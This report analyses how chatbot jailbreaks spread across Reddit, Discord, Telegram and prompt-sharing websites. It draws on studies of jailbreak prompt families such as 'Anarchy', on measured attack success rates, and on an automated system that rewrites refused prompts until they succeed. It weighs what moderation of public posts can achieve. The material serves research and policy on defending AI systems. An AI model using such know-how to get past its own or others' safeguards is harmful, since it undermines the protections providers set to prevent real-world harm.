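# How AI jailbreak techniques spread in private and public channels, and what moderation of public posts can reach

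## Jailbreaks and the channels through which they are shared

A jailbreak is an input, or a way of wording inputs, that gets an AI model to produce output its safeguards are meant to block. The companies behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini train their models to refuse certain requests, such as those for help building a weapon or for a sexual image of a real person. Many also add filters that check the model's inputs and outputs. Users can sometimes get past these safeguards by wording a request in a particular way. The name comes from the early iPhone, which owners "jailbroke" to install software that Apple did not allow.

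Some definitions of a jailbreak are wider, such as MITRE's *LLM Jailbreak*, which also covers changes to the model itself. It is an entry in a catalogue of attack techniques that security teams use as a common vocabulary. The narrower definition, which covers only inputs, matters more for how techniques spread, because an input is usually text, and anyone who has the text can pass it on.

The large providers, the companies that run the models and see the requests sent to them, forbid jailbreaking in their terms. OpenAI's *Usage policies* (2026), in force since 20 November, prohibit "circumventing our safeguards" and "unsolicited safety testing", and offenders may lose access. Anthropic's *Usage Policy* explicitly bans jailbreaking without prior authorization. Its stated purpose is to keep the company's products from contributing to real-world harm, and penalties range from a warning to account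 closure.

Providers also have reputations to protect. In June 2026, a jailbreak of Anthropic's Fable model became the subject of a White House report. Willison (2026), a programmer who follows AI security closely, feared that officials were about to ban any model that could help people secure their code, and quoted an assessment that the prompts had been ordinary defensive requests. People do not always agree on whether an input is a jailbreak.

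### Why people share them

In early 2023 Alex Albert built Jailbreak Chat, a website that collected prompts from Reddit and other forums. Albert also wrote some prompts for the site, and let visitors submit their own and vote on which worked. Albert told Fortune (2023) that getting an answer the model would otherwise withhold was "kind of like a video game".

*Summon a demon and bind it* (Inie, Stray and Derczynski, 2025) reports interviews with 28 people who were attacking language models in the winter of 2022–23, weeks after ChatGPT's release. Most did it in their own time, for fun or out of curiosity. Many also worried about what the models might do if nobody tested them in the open, and some wanted a job in the field. Status was also a motive, and one interviewee recalled a post that 100,000 people saw. The interviewees posted openly and agreed to talk to academics, so the sample leans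 towards the more harmless attackers. The researchers thought it unlikely that anyone would have confessed a crime to them.

In *Prevalence of Security and Privacy Risk-Inducing Usage of AI-based Conversational Agents*, Grosse and Ebert (2025) surveyed 906 British adults who used a chatbot at least weekly in mid-2024. More than a quarter had tried to get an answer after the chatbot refused. Entertainment, testing the limits and wanting a particular piece of information were about equally common reasons. One respondent was writing a book with a gory scene in it.

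Sexual content is another motive, and it ranges from erotic stories to sexual images that men make of women they know. Anthropic's rules exclude erotic chat of any kind, so an adult who wants an erotic story from Claude has a reason to look for a jailbreak. IBTimes UK's *Disturbing Telegram Groups Exposed*, from January 2026, relays an investigation by the newspaper Metro into a group whose members pressed one man for the exact prompt he had used to make a video of a friend of his wife.

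Security researchers share jailbreaks so that someone will fix them, but providers often offer no good way to report them. AI Frontiers' *AI Jailbreak Disclosure Is Broken. Here's How to Fix It* says that many developers have no reporting channel for outsiders and that most existing channels require sweeping non-disclosure agreements. This gives researchers some reason to publish jailbreaks instead of reporting them privately.

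Criminals want help with phishing messages or malicious software, and may also want to sell the jailbreaks they find. Other motives are harder to classify. GNET, a research network on extremism and technology, has recorded "sovereign citizens", who deny that the state's laws bind them, swapping prompts on X and Telegram to get the answers they want from chatbots. Some social media users try jailbreaks on accounts they suspect of being bots, to expose them. *Ignore All Previous Instructions* (2026) treats this practice as a form of peace building.

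### From invention to harm

A jailbreak does damage only after four steps: someone invents it, someone shares it, a new user adopts it, and that user puts the model's answer to harmful use. People often talk about "the spread of jailbreaks" as if these steps were a single event, which causes much confusion.

Developing a jailbreak can take hours. *State of Jailbreaks* (Davies, 2025) reports on tests by the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that examines leading models. Its testers could jailbreak every one of them, but getting help with biological misuse took about five hours, compared with ten minutes for other harmful content. For some models, the time needed to jailbreak them had risen from ten minutes to seven hours within half a year. Sharing is a concern because someone who copies a finished jailbreak skips those hours.

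A small group of people does much of the work of refining jailbreaks. Shen, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *Do Anything Now*, traced jailbreak prompts from December 2022 to December 2023 to 803 user accounts. About 79% of those accounts shared a jailbreak only once, and 28 kept improving theirs for more than a hundred days.

Adopting a jailbreak technique requires little of the user. Creo, Castro Fernandez and Cebrian (2025) compared jailbreak attempts with ordinary chat across more than two million real conversations and found that the attempts were not significantly more complex. It is harder to say how many people adopt a technique they learned from someone else. The British survey cannot be used to determine this because it counts people who argued with the chatbot after a refusal together with people who pasted in something from Reddit. Attempts also do not always work. In *New Bitsight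 Research Shows AI Abuse Is Moving Beyond the Jailbreak Prompt*, Stevens describes the early prompts in circulation as noisy and unverified, and many of them failed.

Most people who adopt a jailbreak seem to do no serious harm with it, according to the survey, though it relies on self-reports. The effect also looks smaller than expected among would-be criminals. Hughes, Collier and Thomas (2026), in *Stand-Alone Complex or Vibercrime?*, drew on a collection of more than 100 million posts from cybercrime forums and chat channels, and concluded in March that commentators had overstated the role of jailbroken models as hacking instructors. Beginners get ready-made scripts from other people, and they value the company as much as the knowledge. This is good evidence about forums that researchers can read, but a closed group of skilled offenders could be quite different.

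The number of posts about jailbreaks does not measure how much misuse occurs. The security firm Flashpoint counted 17.4 million posts about AI and illicit activity in its *AI Threat Report* for October 2026, nearly double the September figure. But that total covers all kinds of illicit AI talk, not only jailbreaks. Sellers also repeat the same advertisement across many channels, and the firm changes its search terms over time. Flashpoint itself warns that posts do not equal people, products or attacks. Estimating harmful uses from posts would require knowing how many people read each post, how many tried the technique, how often it still worked, and what they asked for when it did. Counts can also understate misuse, since a post that nobody counted may reach a determined reader.

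### Public, semi-private and private channels

People share jailbreaks through public, semi-private and private channels, which differ in who has access. Anyone can read a public channel, such as an open subreddit (a topic forum on Reddit), a post on X or a prompt-sharing website. A semi-private channel requires an invitation or a join link but admits strangers. Many servers on the chat service Discord and many groups on the messaging app Telegram are semi-private. A private channel is a direct message or a closed group that lets its members in one by one.

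| Channel | Everyday example | Who can read it | Who can remove a post |
|---|---|---|---|
| Public | A thread on an open subreddit | Anyone, including the provider and outside researchers | The platform and the subreddit's volunteer moderators |
| Semi-private | A Discord server with a join link | Members, the platform, and outsiders who find a working link | The platform and the server's own administrators |
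| Private | A message from one friend to another | The people in the conversation, and the platform unless encryption shuts it out | Mostly the people in the conversation; the platform if it learns of the message |

Labels vary between researchers. *TeleHunt* (Ricaldi, Asanache and Allodi, 2026) calls a Telegram group "private" if it has an invite link and "vetted" if an administrator must approve each member. Its private groups are semi-private by the definition above, and its vetted groups are closer to private.

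The same technique can pass through all of these. In IT Brew's *Research on AI jailbreakers reveals where they go to sell their wares*, Ryan Aliapoulios of Open Measures, a firm that tracks fringe platforms, said people discover jailbreaks on the anonymous message board 4chan, develop them together on Discord and sell them on Telegram. He said they also advertise on X with links to the Discord servers, but called this more an impression than a finding. *PrompTrend* (Gasmi, Guesmi and colleagues, 2025) gives Discord and X much the same roles but places the first discoveries on Reddit. Private sharing predates this pattern. Inie and colleagues heard about group chats where people exchanged ideas, and about an invitation-only Slack workspace for professional testers.

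Who can act against a post depends on the channel. On Reddit, the company enforces sitewide rules, with sanctions that range, by its own account, from "Asking you nicely to knock it off" to permanent suspension. Volunteers enforce the communities' own rules, which Lloyd, Gosciak and colleagues (2024) collected from more than 300,000 public subreddits for *AI Rules?*. The volunteers in a community that exists to share jailbreaks are unlikely to delete them, as are the administrators of a Discord server with that purpose, so enforcement there falls to the platform.

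An AI provider can read public posts on platforms it does not run and ask for their removal, but it cannot delete them. It can also look for jailbreaks in the requests sent to its own model, wherever users learned the technique. If the model is open-weight, however, people can download it and run it on their own machines, where the provider cannot see their requests.

Outside researchers can find many of the channels where jailbreaks are shared, but not all of them. Shen and colleagues found their six Discord servers through a public directory. Ricaldi and colleagues, studying cybercrime in general, started from 86 Telegram communities and followed the pointers in their messages to others. Two weeks later they had 6,022 communities, 3,471 of them criminal. Invite links were by far the most productive kind of pointer, so many groups behind a link are not really hidden. But the odds that a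 pointer led nowhere rose by about half with each week that passed, and this method cannot find groups that never advertise. Security firms try to fill that gap by talking to offenders under cover. ZeroFox acknowledges doing so in *LLM Jailbreak Chatter on the Deep and Dark Web* (2026), and adds that it cannot always verify what it learns.

### What moderation of public posts can miss

Public-post moderation means removing posts, accounts or communities from public channels, or hiding them from search. A technique can escape it in three ways.

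If two people work out a jailbreak in a direct message and pass it to friends, moderators may never see it, and there is no public post to remove.

Moderators may also remove a post after others have copied it. When Shen and colleagues tested the prompts in their collection, the oldest of the five most effective had been online for more than 240 days. Removing it then would have left any copies online. How much a delay matters depends on how long the technique keeps working, and many techniques do stop working. Inie and colleagues describe prompts as fragile and liable to fail from one day to the next as providers update their models.

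Moderation may instead move the sharing elsewhere, which is known as displacement. After Reddit banned a large jailbreak community in December 2025, Cubbins (2025) reported that Discord servers were filling up with its former users. Displacement can still help moderators, because a server that newcomers must find and join probably reaches fewer of them than an open page that turns up in a search. But if the 28 persistent refiners move and the curious drop out, the ban has cut the audience without reducing the supply of jailbreaks.

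People who study jailbreaks disagree about how much private channels matter. Some hold, in line with a 2023 claim that sharing was shifting to private platforms, that the important exchanges now happen on Discord, on Telegram and in closed groups, and that moderators of public posts are looking in the wrong place. Others hold that private groups may well invent and refine jailbreaks, but that most users still learn them from public material that is easy to find, so removing that material would stop more people than infiltrating closed groups. Evidence about where jailbreaks first appear helps show how they are invented and shared, but it does not settle where most users pick them up, which is much harder to observe.

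## What two measurements of jailbreak sharing found, 2023 and 2025

The claim that jailbreak sharing was shifting to private platforms comes from the first version of a study by Shen and colleagues, released in August 2023. The study was the first attempt to collect jailbreaks from many places and compare where they appeared. The researchers followed the sharing to the end of 2023 for their 2024 version, in which they dropped the claim and reported a shift to public websites. Gasmi and colleagues made a similar collection in early 2025 and found more jailbreaks on Discord than anywhere else.

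These are the best available counts of how sharing divides between public and semi-private channels. It is easy to read too much into them, because neither team could see into private channels and each team's choice of sources considerably affected its results.

### Fourteen sources

Shen and colleagues drew their collection from 14 sources: three subreddits, six Discord servers, three prompt-sharing websites and two datasets compiled by others. They ranked subreddits by the number of posts mentioning ChatGPT, went through the top 20 and kept those where they could tell jailbreaks from ordinary chatter. The three they kept were r/ChatGPT (2.3 million members at the time), r/ChatGPTPromptGenius (97,500) and r/ChatGPTJailbreak (13,500). Reddit banned r/ChatGPTJailbreak in December 2025.

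To find Discord servers, they searched for "ChatGPT" on Disboard, a public server directory. Of the 20 results with the most members, six had a channel for collecting prompts. The websites were FlowGPT, where users upload and tag prompts; AIPRM, a browser extension with a prompt library; and Alex Albert's Jailbreak Chat. According to *JailbreaksOverTime* (2025), Jailbreak Chat ran until 2024 and listed the prompts with the most net votes first.

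The researchers found candidate jailbreaks mainly through users' own tags. When a post had a label such as "Jailbreak" or "Bypass", a program extracted the prompt and the researchers reviewed the result by hand. To test whether the category was clear enough to count, three people independently labelled 200 of the supposed jailbreaks and 200 ordinary prompts, and they agreed almost perfectly. The collection therefore probably contains few prompts that are not jailbreaks, but this test does not measure how many jailbreaks it misses. The method could not find those that users shared without a label or in a server's general chat.

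The total also counts each prompt equally, whatever the size of its audience, so a jailbreak on a subreddit with 2.3 million members and one in a side channel of a Discord server each add one. By the end of April 2023, r/ChatGPT had yielded 108 jailbreaks from 79,436 posts, and a Discord server named BreakGPT had yielded 17 from 19 posts. These ratios are not comparable, because the researchers went through the whole subreddit but only the server's prompt channel.

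### Discord first, then websites

The first version covers 666 jailbreaks from late December 2022 to early May 2023. The second covers 1,405, up to December 2023. The totals below group the sources by platform.

| Platform | Jailbreaks to May 2023 | Share | Jailbreaks to December 2023 | Share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reddit | 205 | 31% | 425 | 30% |
| Discord | 295 | 44% | 469 | 33% |
| Prompt-sharing websites | 164 | 25% | 509 | 36% |
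| Datasets | 2 | under 1% | 2 | under 1% |
| Total | 666 | | 1,405 | |

In the first version, Discord was well ahead. The researchers concluded that people were deliberately moving the origin of jailbreaks from public platforms to private ones and warned providers that watching public platforms might no longer be enough.

The six Discord servers that the paper classed as private were semi-private at most. It called them private because nobody can enter a server without an invite link, but they were among the larger ChatGPT servers in a directory that exists to help strangers find servers. The paper more accurately describes its material as "publicly available data" when explaining why the work needed no ethics review. Activity on those servers in the spring of 2023 was not evidence about closed groups or direct messages, which the researchers could not see.

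With eight more months of data, the ranking changed. Discord's share fell from 44% to 33%, and the websites, which anyone can open in a browser, moved from last place among the three main platforms to first. The totals for the year understate the change because it came late. From September 2023 onwards, the websites supplied more than 75% of new jailbreaks. The 2024 version therefore reaches nearly the opposite conclusion from the 2023 version, so anyone who cites only the earlier one is citing a finding that has been replaced.

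The researchers' explanation is that users of prompt-sharing websites had begun to package a jailbreak with a model and release the pair as a kind of service. They say Reddit and Discord were used more to promote these services.

That may be right, but the numbers allow a less cheerful reading. Subtracting the first count from the second gives a rough idea of what happened in between, assuming the researchers did not much revise the early months. Discord had supplied about 74 jailbreaks a month up to the end of April 2023, and then about 22 a month until December. Reddit fell from about 51 a month to about 28. The websites went from roughly 40 to 43. On these averages the websites hardly grew at all. They gained share because people posted fewer labelled jailbreaks on Reddit and Discord. (An average over eight months could conceal a surge in the autumn.)

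The data don't show why the Discord servers slowed down. Their members may have lost interest once the novelty wore off, moved to FlowGPT, or moved to servers that no directory lists. If they moved to unlisted servers, sharing actually shifted towards private channels, but the collection recorded a shift towards public ones because only public sharing was still visible.

A concentration of jailbreak prompts on websites would make moderation somewhat easier. Three of the 11 largest groups of similar prompts in the collection appeared mostly on a single platform. Two of those three appeared only on FlowGPT, so one company could have deleted every copy that the researchers knew of. It may not have wanted to, since users openly tagged their uploads there as jailbreaks.

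### Families of prompts

To trace how jailbreaks spread, Shen and colleagues compared every pair of prompts by edit distance, the number of single-character changes needed to turn one text into another. They linked pairs that were sufficiently alike and ran a standard algorithm to find clusters of linked prompts. They called the resulting 131 clusters "communities", a technical term for clusters in a network. The name has misled readers, because each community is a set of similar prompts, not a group of people. *ChatGPT as a Surveillance Assistant?* (2026) refers to "131 jailbreak communities over platforms such as Reddit and Discord", which a reader could easily take to mean 131 forums of jailbreakers. The people were spread across at most 14 sources. "Family" is a safer word for a set of prompts that descend from one another.

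About nine in ten families had fewer than nine prompts, and on average these appeared in two sources, came from two accounts and lasted 42 days. The larger families averaged seven sources, 24 accounts and 208 days. The researchers suggest that people copy and vary a jailbreak that works, while one that fails to catch on soon disappears. This fits the comments, where users often discussed whether a prompt worked. Part of the difference is due to size alone, though, since a family with two prompts cannot appear in seven sources.

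Comparing texts can also miss jailbreaks that spread privately, because it matches wording rather than technique. It catches people who copy a prompt and edit it. But if one person explains the idea of a jailbreak to a friend in a direct message, and the friend writes and posts a new version, the method will probably put that version in a different family or in none.

Large families typically appeared first on Reddit or Discord and reached the websites an average of 23 days later. The first prompt in the earliest family, which the researchers named "Basic", appeared on r/ChatGPTPromptGenius on 8 January 2023, and variants began to appear on other subreddits and on Discord about a month later. Families that began on Discord took longer to spread beyond it.

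### The "Anarchy" prompts

The family that took longest is the best documented case of people trying to keep a jailbreak out of public view. The researchers named it "Anarchy", after a word that recurs in its prompts.

The "Anarchy" family of prompts first appeared on Discord on 3 April 2023. The first version of the study found it only there, which fit the conclusion that jailbreaks were moving to private channels. But the collection from Reddit and Discord stopped on 30 April, less than four weeks after the family first appeared. With the longer data, Shen and colleagues found that "Anarchy" prompts reached the websites after 109 days (about 21 July) and Reddit after 142 (about 23 August), both after the first collection had ended.

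The delay was nearly five times the average for websites, and it seems to have been deliberate. In Discord comments around the prompts, the researchers found members explicitly asking others not to share them on public platforms, to avoid detection. The researchers say only that the delay "may be intentional", but the requests are hard to explain any other way.

The prompts circulated for more than three months in a server that strangers could join, where members had been asked to be discreet, before they appeared in public posts. A moderator of public posts would have had nothing to remove before late July. A provider was in a better position, because an OpenAI employee could have found the prompts in April by joining the server from a directory, as the researchers did. The members were out of public view, but a closed group would have hidden them much better.

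The first version of the study also measured each family's attack success rate, the share of forbidden requests that a model answers when a given jailbreak is used. On GPT-3.5, then the standard model behind ChatGPT, the "Anarchy" prompts that users were hiding averaged 51.5%, the second-lowest figure among the eight large families known at the time. The model answered 41% of the same questions with no jailbreak, since it rarely refused questions on some of the forbidden topics, such as legal and financial advice. The "Advanced" family, which people copied freely from platform to platform, averaged 87.6%. "Anarchy" did better on pornography and hate speech, which may be what its users valued. Still, this case doesn't support the idea that people keep the strongest jailbreaks to themselves and share the weak ones.

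In all, 22 accounts shared prompts from the family. The last of these prompts in the collection dates from 9 September, 17 days after the family first appeared on Reddit. Publicity may have stopped the sharing, but people may equally have grown bored with the prompts or found that they no longer worked.

Both dates could be too late, so the family may have stayed private for a shorter or longer time than recorded. Someone may have posted an "Anarchy" prompt on X or on a website outside the 14 sources well before July, or shared one by direct message before 3 April. This is also only one family out of 11, so it shows that people sometimes hold jailbreaks back but is far too little evidence to estimate how often.

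### One-time posters and persistent ones

The 28 accounts that shared jailbreaks for more than 100 days posted about nine each. If no prompt is counted twice, these 3.5% of accounts contributed about 250 jailbreaks, or 18% of the collection. The most active was a Discord account that refined and shared 36 jailbreaks on three servers between February and October 2023, and quickly transferred them from GPT-3.5 to newer models such as GPT-4 and Google's Bard.

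Sharing was concentrated, but less so than it first appears. On the same assumption, the 632 one-time posters account for about 45% of the collection. Banning all 28 persistent accounts on their first day would have prevented less than a fifth of the sharing, plus whatever other people built on it, and a platform gains little by banning someone who posts one jailbreak and never returns. The strongest reason for banning the 28 is that they kept adapting their jailbreaks as models changed, while most one-time posters presumably did not. Anyone who changed usernames, or used one name on Reddit and another on Discord, would also be counted as two casual posters instead of one committed one.

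Discord accounts in the collection published an average of 2.6 jailbreaks and 2.2 ordinary prompts each. The researchers suggest that the enclosed setting may encourage people to share more jailbreaks. But the gap is small, and the researchers had chosen servers with channels for collecting prompts, particularly jailbreaks, so a high number of jailbreaks is unsurprising.

### The update of November 2023

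For most of 2023, the jailbreaks in circulation worked well, at least in tests. Shen and colleagues tried 55 prompts from the large families on the March 2023 version of GPT-3.5. The average attack success rate was 68.5%, and 37 of the prompts exceeded 80%.

In November 2023 OpenAI released an updated version of ChatGPT. When the researchers retested the prompts, most of the known jailbreaks had become much less effective, although moderators had removed none of them from FlowGPT, Reddit or the Discord channels. A model update like this also weakens prompts shared in private channels, even if no one monitors those channels.

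Users adapted their jailbreaks over the year. The average length of new jailbreaks rose and peaked in June, September and November 2023, when OpenAI released versions with stronger safeguards. The "Basic" family disappeared from the collection after October, which the researchers attributed to continued patching by providers.

All this was three years ago, and much of the collection targeted one product of that period. FlowGPT required uploaders to name the model a prompt was for, and they named GPT-3.5 for 90% of the jailbreaks. The dataset is still valuable as a history of how people shared jailbreaks in ChatGPT's first year, but it is a weak guide to where they share them now.

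### Discord again in 2025

Gasmi and colleagues studied jailbreak sharing with PrompTrend, a system of software agents that checked a list of sources every hour. Between January and May 2025, it covered three subreddits, code repositories on GitHub, Discord servers about AI, X, and specialized security forums. The agents searched for 127 terms related to vulnerabilities, and a language model judged how relevant the results were. This produced 352 candidates, of which 312 were readable. Merging near-duplicates left 198 distinct prompts, which the paper sometimes calls vulnerabilities and sometimes jailbreaks.

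The team then tested the prompts on nine models, four from OpenAI and five from Anthropic, putting each prompt through 71 kinds of alteration.

| Platform | Prompts | Share | Success rate, all models | Anthropic models | OpenAI models |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Discord | 85 | 42.9% | 2.8% | 3.9% | 1.6% |
| Reddit | 62 | 31.3% | 2.1% | 2.4% | 1.7% |
| GitHub | 36 | 18.2% | 1.3% | 0.9% | 1.8% |
| Security forums | 15 | 7.6% | 1.7% | 1.9% | 1.5% |

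Discord ranks highest on both measures. About one in 36 attempts using prompts from Discord succeeded (2.8%), compared with one in 48 for Reddit and one in 77 for GitHub. The team describes the differences between platforms as consistent but modest. Against OpenAI's models, however, prompts from GitHub succeeded slightly more often than the rest.

These rates are not directly comparable with the 68.5% of 2023, so they don't show that jailbreaks became twenty or thirty times weaker. The models were newer and better defended, which surely accounts for some of the drop. But the 2025 figures average over 71 alterations of every prompt, and many of those may have stopped a jailbreak from working when it would have worked as its author wrote it. The same paper gives success rates of 11% and 17% in an analysis of 22,152 test runs, so the rate depends heavily on which runs are averaged.

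The 42.9% for Discord is close to the 44% in the first version of the earlier study, but this is not evidence that Discord's role held steady, because a platform's share depends on which other sources are counted. The two studies counted different ones. Gasmi and colleagues did not monitor prompt-sharing websites, which had supplied more than three-quarters of new jailbreaks in late 2023, or r/ChatGPTJailbreak, the subreddit most obviously devoted to the subject, which was still open at the time. Leaving websites and datasets out of the 2023 totals would raise Discord's share in the earlier study from 33% to 52%.

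The team monitored X, but the four platforms in the results account for all 198 prompts, so X contributed none. People certainly post jailbreaks on X. They may have posted them as screenshots or in words that the 127 search terms did not match, or the team may have kept copies from other platforms when it merged near-duplicates.

The paper reports that Discord accounts for 42.9% of "first-seen" jailbreaks, but the study cannot establish where a jailbreak first appeared. The paper describes the work as a snapshot and leaves tracking over time to later research. A prompt collected from Discord could already have been on Reddit the week before. The paper also contains three different accounts of the usual order, none of them based on dated observations. In the review of earlier research, people make the first discoveries on Reddit. In an illustrative diagram, a jailbreak starts on security forums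 and reaches Reddit last. In the discussion of the results, people invent jailbreaks on Discord, and the jailbreaks then spread to other platforms.

The team had some of the material needed to trace how jailbreaks spread. Merging near-duplicates removed 114 of the 312 readable items, more than a third. These were repeat appearances of the same jailbreaks, and the dates and locations of the copies might have given some evidence of which way they travelled. A snapshot can also miss later spread. The "Anarchy" prompts stayed on Discord for 109 days, and a five-month snapshot that ended during that time would have recorded them only as Discord prompts.

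### What researchers cannot collect

Both teams studied what they could collect, which is not a random sample of what people share. To be included in the 2023 study, a Discord server had to list itself in a directory, mention ChatGPT in its listing, rank among the 20 largest results and have a channel for prompts. These requirements favour groups that want to be found and exclude a few friends sharing prompts on an unlisted server. The study did not cover direct messages either. Gasmi and colleagues list private channels and languages other than English among the things they left out.

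The percentages in both studies therefore cover only the jailbreaks the researchers saw. If private channels outside the 2023 study carried as many jailbreaks as all 14 of its sources combined, the websites' share would fall from 36% to 18%. If those channels carried almost none, it would stay near 36%. Nobody knows which is closer to the truth, and counting public posts more carefully would not help, because the number of jailbreaks in the uncounted channels would still be unknown.

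If different ways of searching rarely find the same things, the search has probably missed a lot. Ricaldi and colleagues searched for cybercrime groups on Telegram and rarely came across a group they had already found by another route, especially when they started from links on the open web. They take this as a sign that they missed many groups. Most of the groups they found were public or only lightly gated, as one would expect from a method that follows links. Nobody seems to have published a similar check of overlap for jailbreaks.

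Gasmi and colleagues scored each prompt for risk on a scale of 0 to 100, found nothing above 47, and suggested that the most dangerous jailbreaks probably stay in criminal forums or private research. They may well be right, but a low maximum score in a public sample is weak evidence, because very dangerous jailbreaks might be rare everywhere. The score was also an average of three components, one of which measured engagement with the prompt, so a dangerous jailbreak that few people had noticed would have scored lower.

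The collection bias overstates the role of public channels in inventing and exchanging jailbreaks, but the measurements could easily understate their role in how people learn about jailbreaks. Public posts can reach far more people than private ones, so weighting jailbreaks by number of readers might show that public channels matter even more than the websites' 75% suggests. Neither team had data on readers.

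They also had no data on use. A researcher can first see a jailbreak no earlier than the day someone posts it in a monitored place. Its inventor had probably used it before then, perhaps for weeks, and may have shown it to others. Most people who copied it afterwards left no public trace.

The most complete record of people copying each other's attacks comes from Tensor Trust, a game in which players try to talk their way past the AI guarding another player's account. Players can see the attacks made on their own accounts, and the game logs them all, so researchers can check whether a player had received a text before using it. *What Victims Take Away* (2026) reports that texts the player had previously received accounted for 23.2% of successful break-ins. Players were much more likely to reuse an attack that had beaten them than one that had nearly done so. This is a rare measurement of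 copying from one person to another, but the attacks are closely related to jailbreaks, not identical to them, and the game shows every victim the attack text, which doesn't usually happen elsewhere. The log also misses copying outside the game, so an attack learned from a friend on Discord would look original.

### The nearest thing to a count for 2026

No study from 2026 appears to count jailbreaks across platforms as the two earlier projects did. The closest is the work on cybercrime forums by Hughes and colleagues, who extended their data to 10 July 2026, for a total of 175,290 AI-related discussion threads. They read samples of these, including 575 threads for the most recent period, and tracked topics automatically.

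The researchers saw forum members asking for and sharing jailbreaks for ChatGPT and other mainstream models, though on a modest scale. Up to the end of 2025, the topic covering jailbreaks never had more than 100 new threads in a month. That is probably an undercount, since the software left many threads unsorted, including 44% of those in a set of boards the researchers used as a check. Jailbreaking was still a major concern for forum members in the first half of 2026, and the methods had become more elaborate as the AI companies blocked the simpler ones.

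On the cybercrime forums, early successes gave way to widespread frustration after late 2024. Working jailbreaks became hard to find, and those that members did find usually lasted a few days or a week. In 2023, jailbreaks took 23 days on average to get from Reddit or Discord to a prompt-sharing website. If that pace still held, a jailbreak that lasted a week would stop working about two weeks before it reached a website, and the websites would be filling up with prompts that no longer work on the leading models. Sharing may have sped up since, and cybercrime forum members are not typical of everyone who jailbreaks a chatbot. But if publicity helps get jailbreaks fixed, their short lifespan gives anyone who has a working one a stronger reason to keep it private.

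Open-weight models are the exception. Hughes and colleagues found that forum members had turned to sharing well-established jailbreaks for models that people run on their own machines. Members got worse and slower answers from these models, but a downloaded copy does not change when the developer improves its safeguards, so jailbreaks that work on it will keep working, including those in old public posts.

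## How individual users learn to jailbreak

Someone who wants to jailbreak a chatbot can find a method in a public post, get one from a friend, colleague or fellow group member, or work one out alone. Some people buy access instead of learning. Moderators who delete public posts directly affect only the first of these routes. Researchers also can't tell from post counts which route people took. Most accounts in Shen and colleagues' collection shared one jailbreak and never returned, and such an account may belong to an inventor or to someone who copied the text from a friend.

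Researchers know much less about how people learn jailbreaks than about where they post them. The evidence shows that many people can get past a refusal without help, at least when the request is fairly mild, but it doesn't show how many jailbreak users learned from someone they know.

### Working it out alone

Many people start jailbreaking after a chatbot refuses a request. Grosse and Ebert asked their British respondents whether a chatbot had ever refused a task, and then whether they had tried to get the answer anyway. The questions didn't use the word "jailbreak", since people can do it without knowing the term. About 42% of those who answered had been refused. Of the 338 people who answered the follow-up question, 231 had tried to get around the refusal, and half of those had tried several times.

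About two-thirds of the people who were refused tried to get past the refusal. Most of them probably didn't look for a Reddit thread first. But this figure includes failed attempts, and someone who rephrases a question may well get the same refusal again.

Yu, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *Don't Listen To Me*, tested whether people could jailbreak a model on their own. They recruited 92 people through social media and word of mouth, all of whom had used ChatGPT before. The researchers classed the half who had rated their knowledge of jailbreaking at 5 or less out of 10 as novices, and the other half as experts. Participants had to get GPT-3.5 to help write a believable fake news story, with as many attempts as they liked. The researchers explained what a jailbreak is but showed no examples, and told participants not to communicate with anyone during the task.

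Of the 46 novices, 39 began by asking for the story directly, and the model refused every time. Twenty-one then made small changes to the request, which also failed. Novices next came up with approaches similar to those already circulating online, and their prompts were more varied than the experts'. Some found an approach that the researchers treated as new, even after collecting 448 jailbreaks from websites, Reddit, Discord and elsewhere. Everyone who used it got at least one detailed answer.

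In the study by Yu and colleagues, experts generally got more detailed answers and succeeded more often than novices, some of whom failed at every attempt. The paper's conclusion that people often succeeded "regardless of their expertise" is therefore generous. Of the experts, 41 (about nine in ten) imitated existing jailbreaks to some degree, often reusing well-known keywords. Shared knowledge seems to have helped, though many people succeeded without it.

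Participants could quit at any time, and they made many failed attempts. The researchers later reused 766 of these attempts, an average of more than eight per person. Half of the participants could also use ChatGPT for help, but this made no statistically significant difference to the best answer they obtained.

Automation did make a difference. The researchers built a system in which one language model repeatedly rewrote a failed prompt and another graded the result. It turned 729 of the 766 failures (95%) into successes. A user can run someone else's software of this kind without help from a knowledgeable friend or a public post. Both the models doing this work and the models they attack have become far more capable since then, so we can infer little from the 95% success rate about how well a similar system would do today.

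The same caution applies to the whole experiment, because it tested only one request, which was far from the most dangerous a person could make, on one model that is now several generations old. The participants knew that jailbreaks existed, and a "novice" who scored 5 out of 10 may have read a lot about them. The UK AI Security Institute's testers have since needed hours to get some kinds of answers from leading models. A beginner with no examples would presumably do much worse at those tasks than the novices did with a fake news story.

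### Why independent invention limits any policy on sharing

If a person would have worked out a jailbreak anyway, deleting the post they would have learned it from will at best delay them by an afternoon. This limits what any policy aimed at sharing can achieve, whether it involves removing public posts or infiltrating closed groups.

An example with invented numbers shows how to estimate the misuse that moderation could prevent. Suppose that 80% of the people who misuse a model learned their jailbreak from someone else, and that a quarter of those people would otherwise have found one alone. Stopping all public and private sharing would then prevent 60% of the misuse. If only half of the learning from others happened through public posts, perfect moderation of those posts would prevent 30%, assuming nobody who missed a post asked a friend instead.

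The limit on what restricting the sharing of jailbreaks can achieve should be lowest for mild requests, because beginners can manage these by themselves. It should be higher for requests that take a skilled tester several hours, because few people would put in that time or know how to use it. If this is right, restricting sharing does the most good for the most closely guarded output, and very little for erotic stories or rude jokes.

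Self-rated experts did better in the experiment by Yu and colleagues, so the people who would work out jailbreaks without shared material are probably more skilled than average. A policy that stopped all sharing would mainly stop casual users. That could still prevent a great deal of harm if the harm comes from many people doing something easy, such as making sexual images of classmates. It would do much less to stop a patient criminal.

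Removing posts also doesn't stop people from knowing that jailbreaking is possible. The novices began with little more than that knowledge, which anyone can get from a news report. One person Inie and colleagues interviewed had written publicly about jailbreaks and received a single complaint, from someone who thought the publicity was turning jailbreaking into a new passion.

### Learning from a community

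The 28 people in those interviews described jailbreaking as much more social than it was in the experiment. Many said they took inspiration from each other's prompts, and they were careful to credit others. One who had written a blog post about jailbreaks insisted that most of the examples in it were other people's work.

Another interviewee said the scene was perhaps a dozen active people on Twitter (now X), who ended up in various group chats. Someone would post something odd, and the others would adopt the idea or pass it back and forth, which the interviewee compared to improvised theatre. In this account, public and private channels were hard to separate because people noticed each other through public posts, kept talking in private, and posted some of the results.

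Even professionals started from public material. Some interviewees worked on red teams, which attack a company's own systems to find weaknesses before others do. One recalled trying an academic framework first, then going back to "square one" and doing what Twitter users had done for the previous six months. Red team members had expert colleagues to learn from, but those colleagues were also new to the subject.

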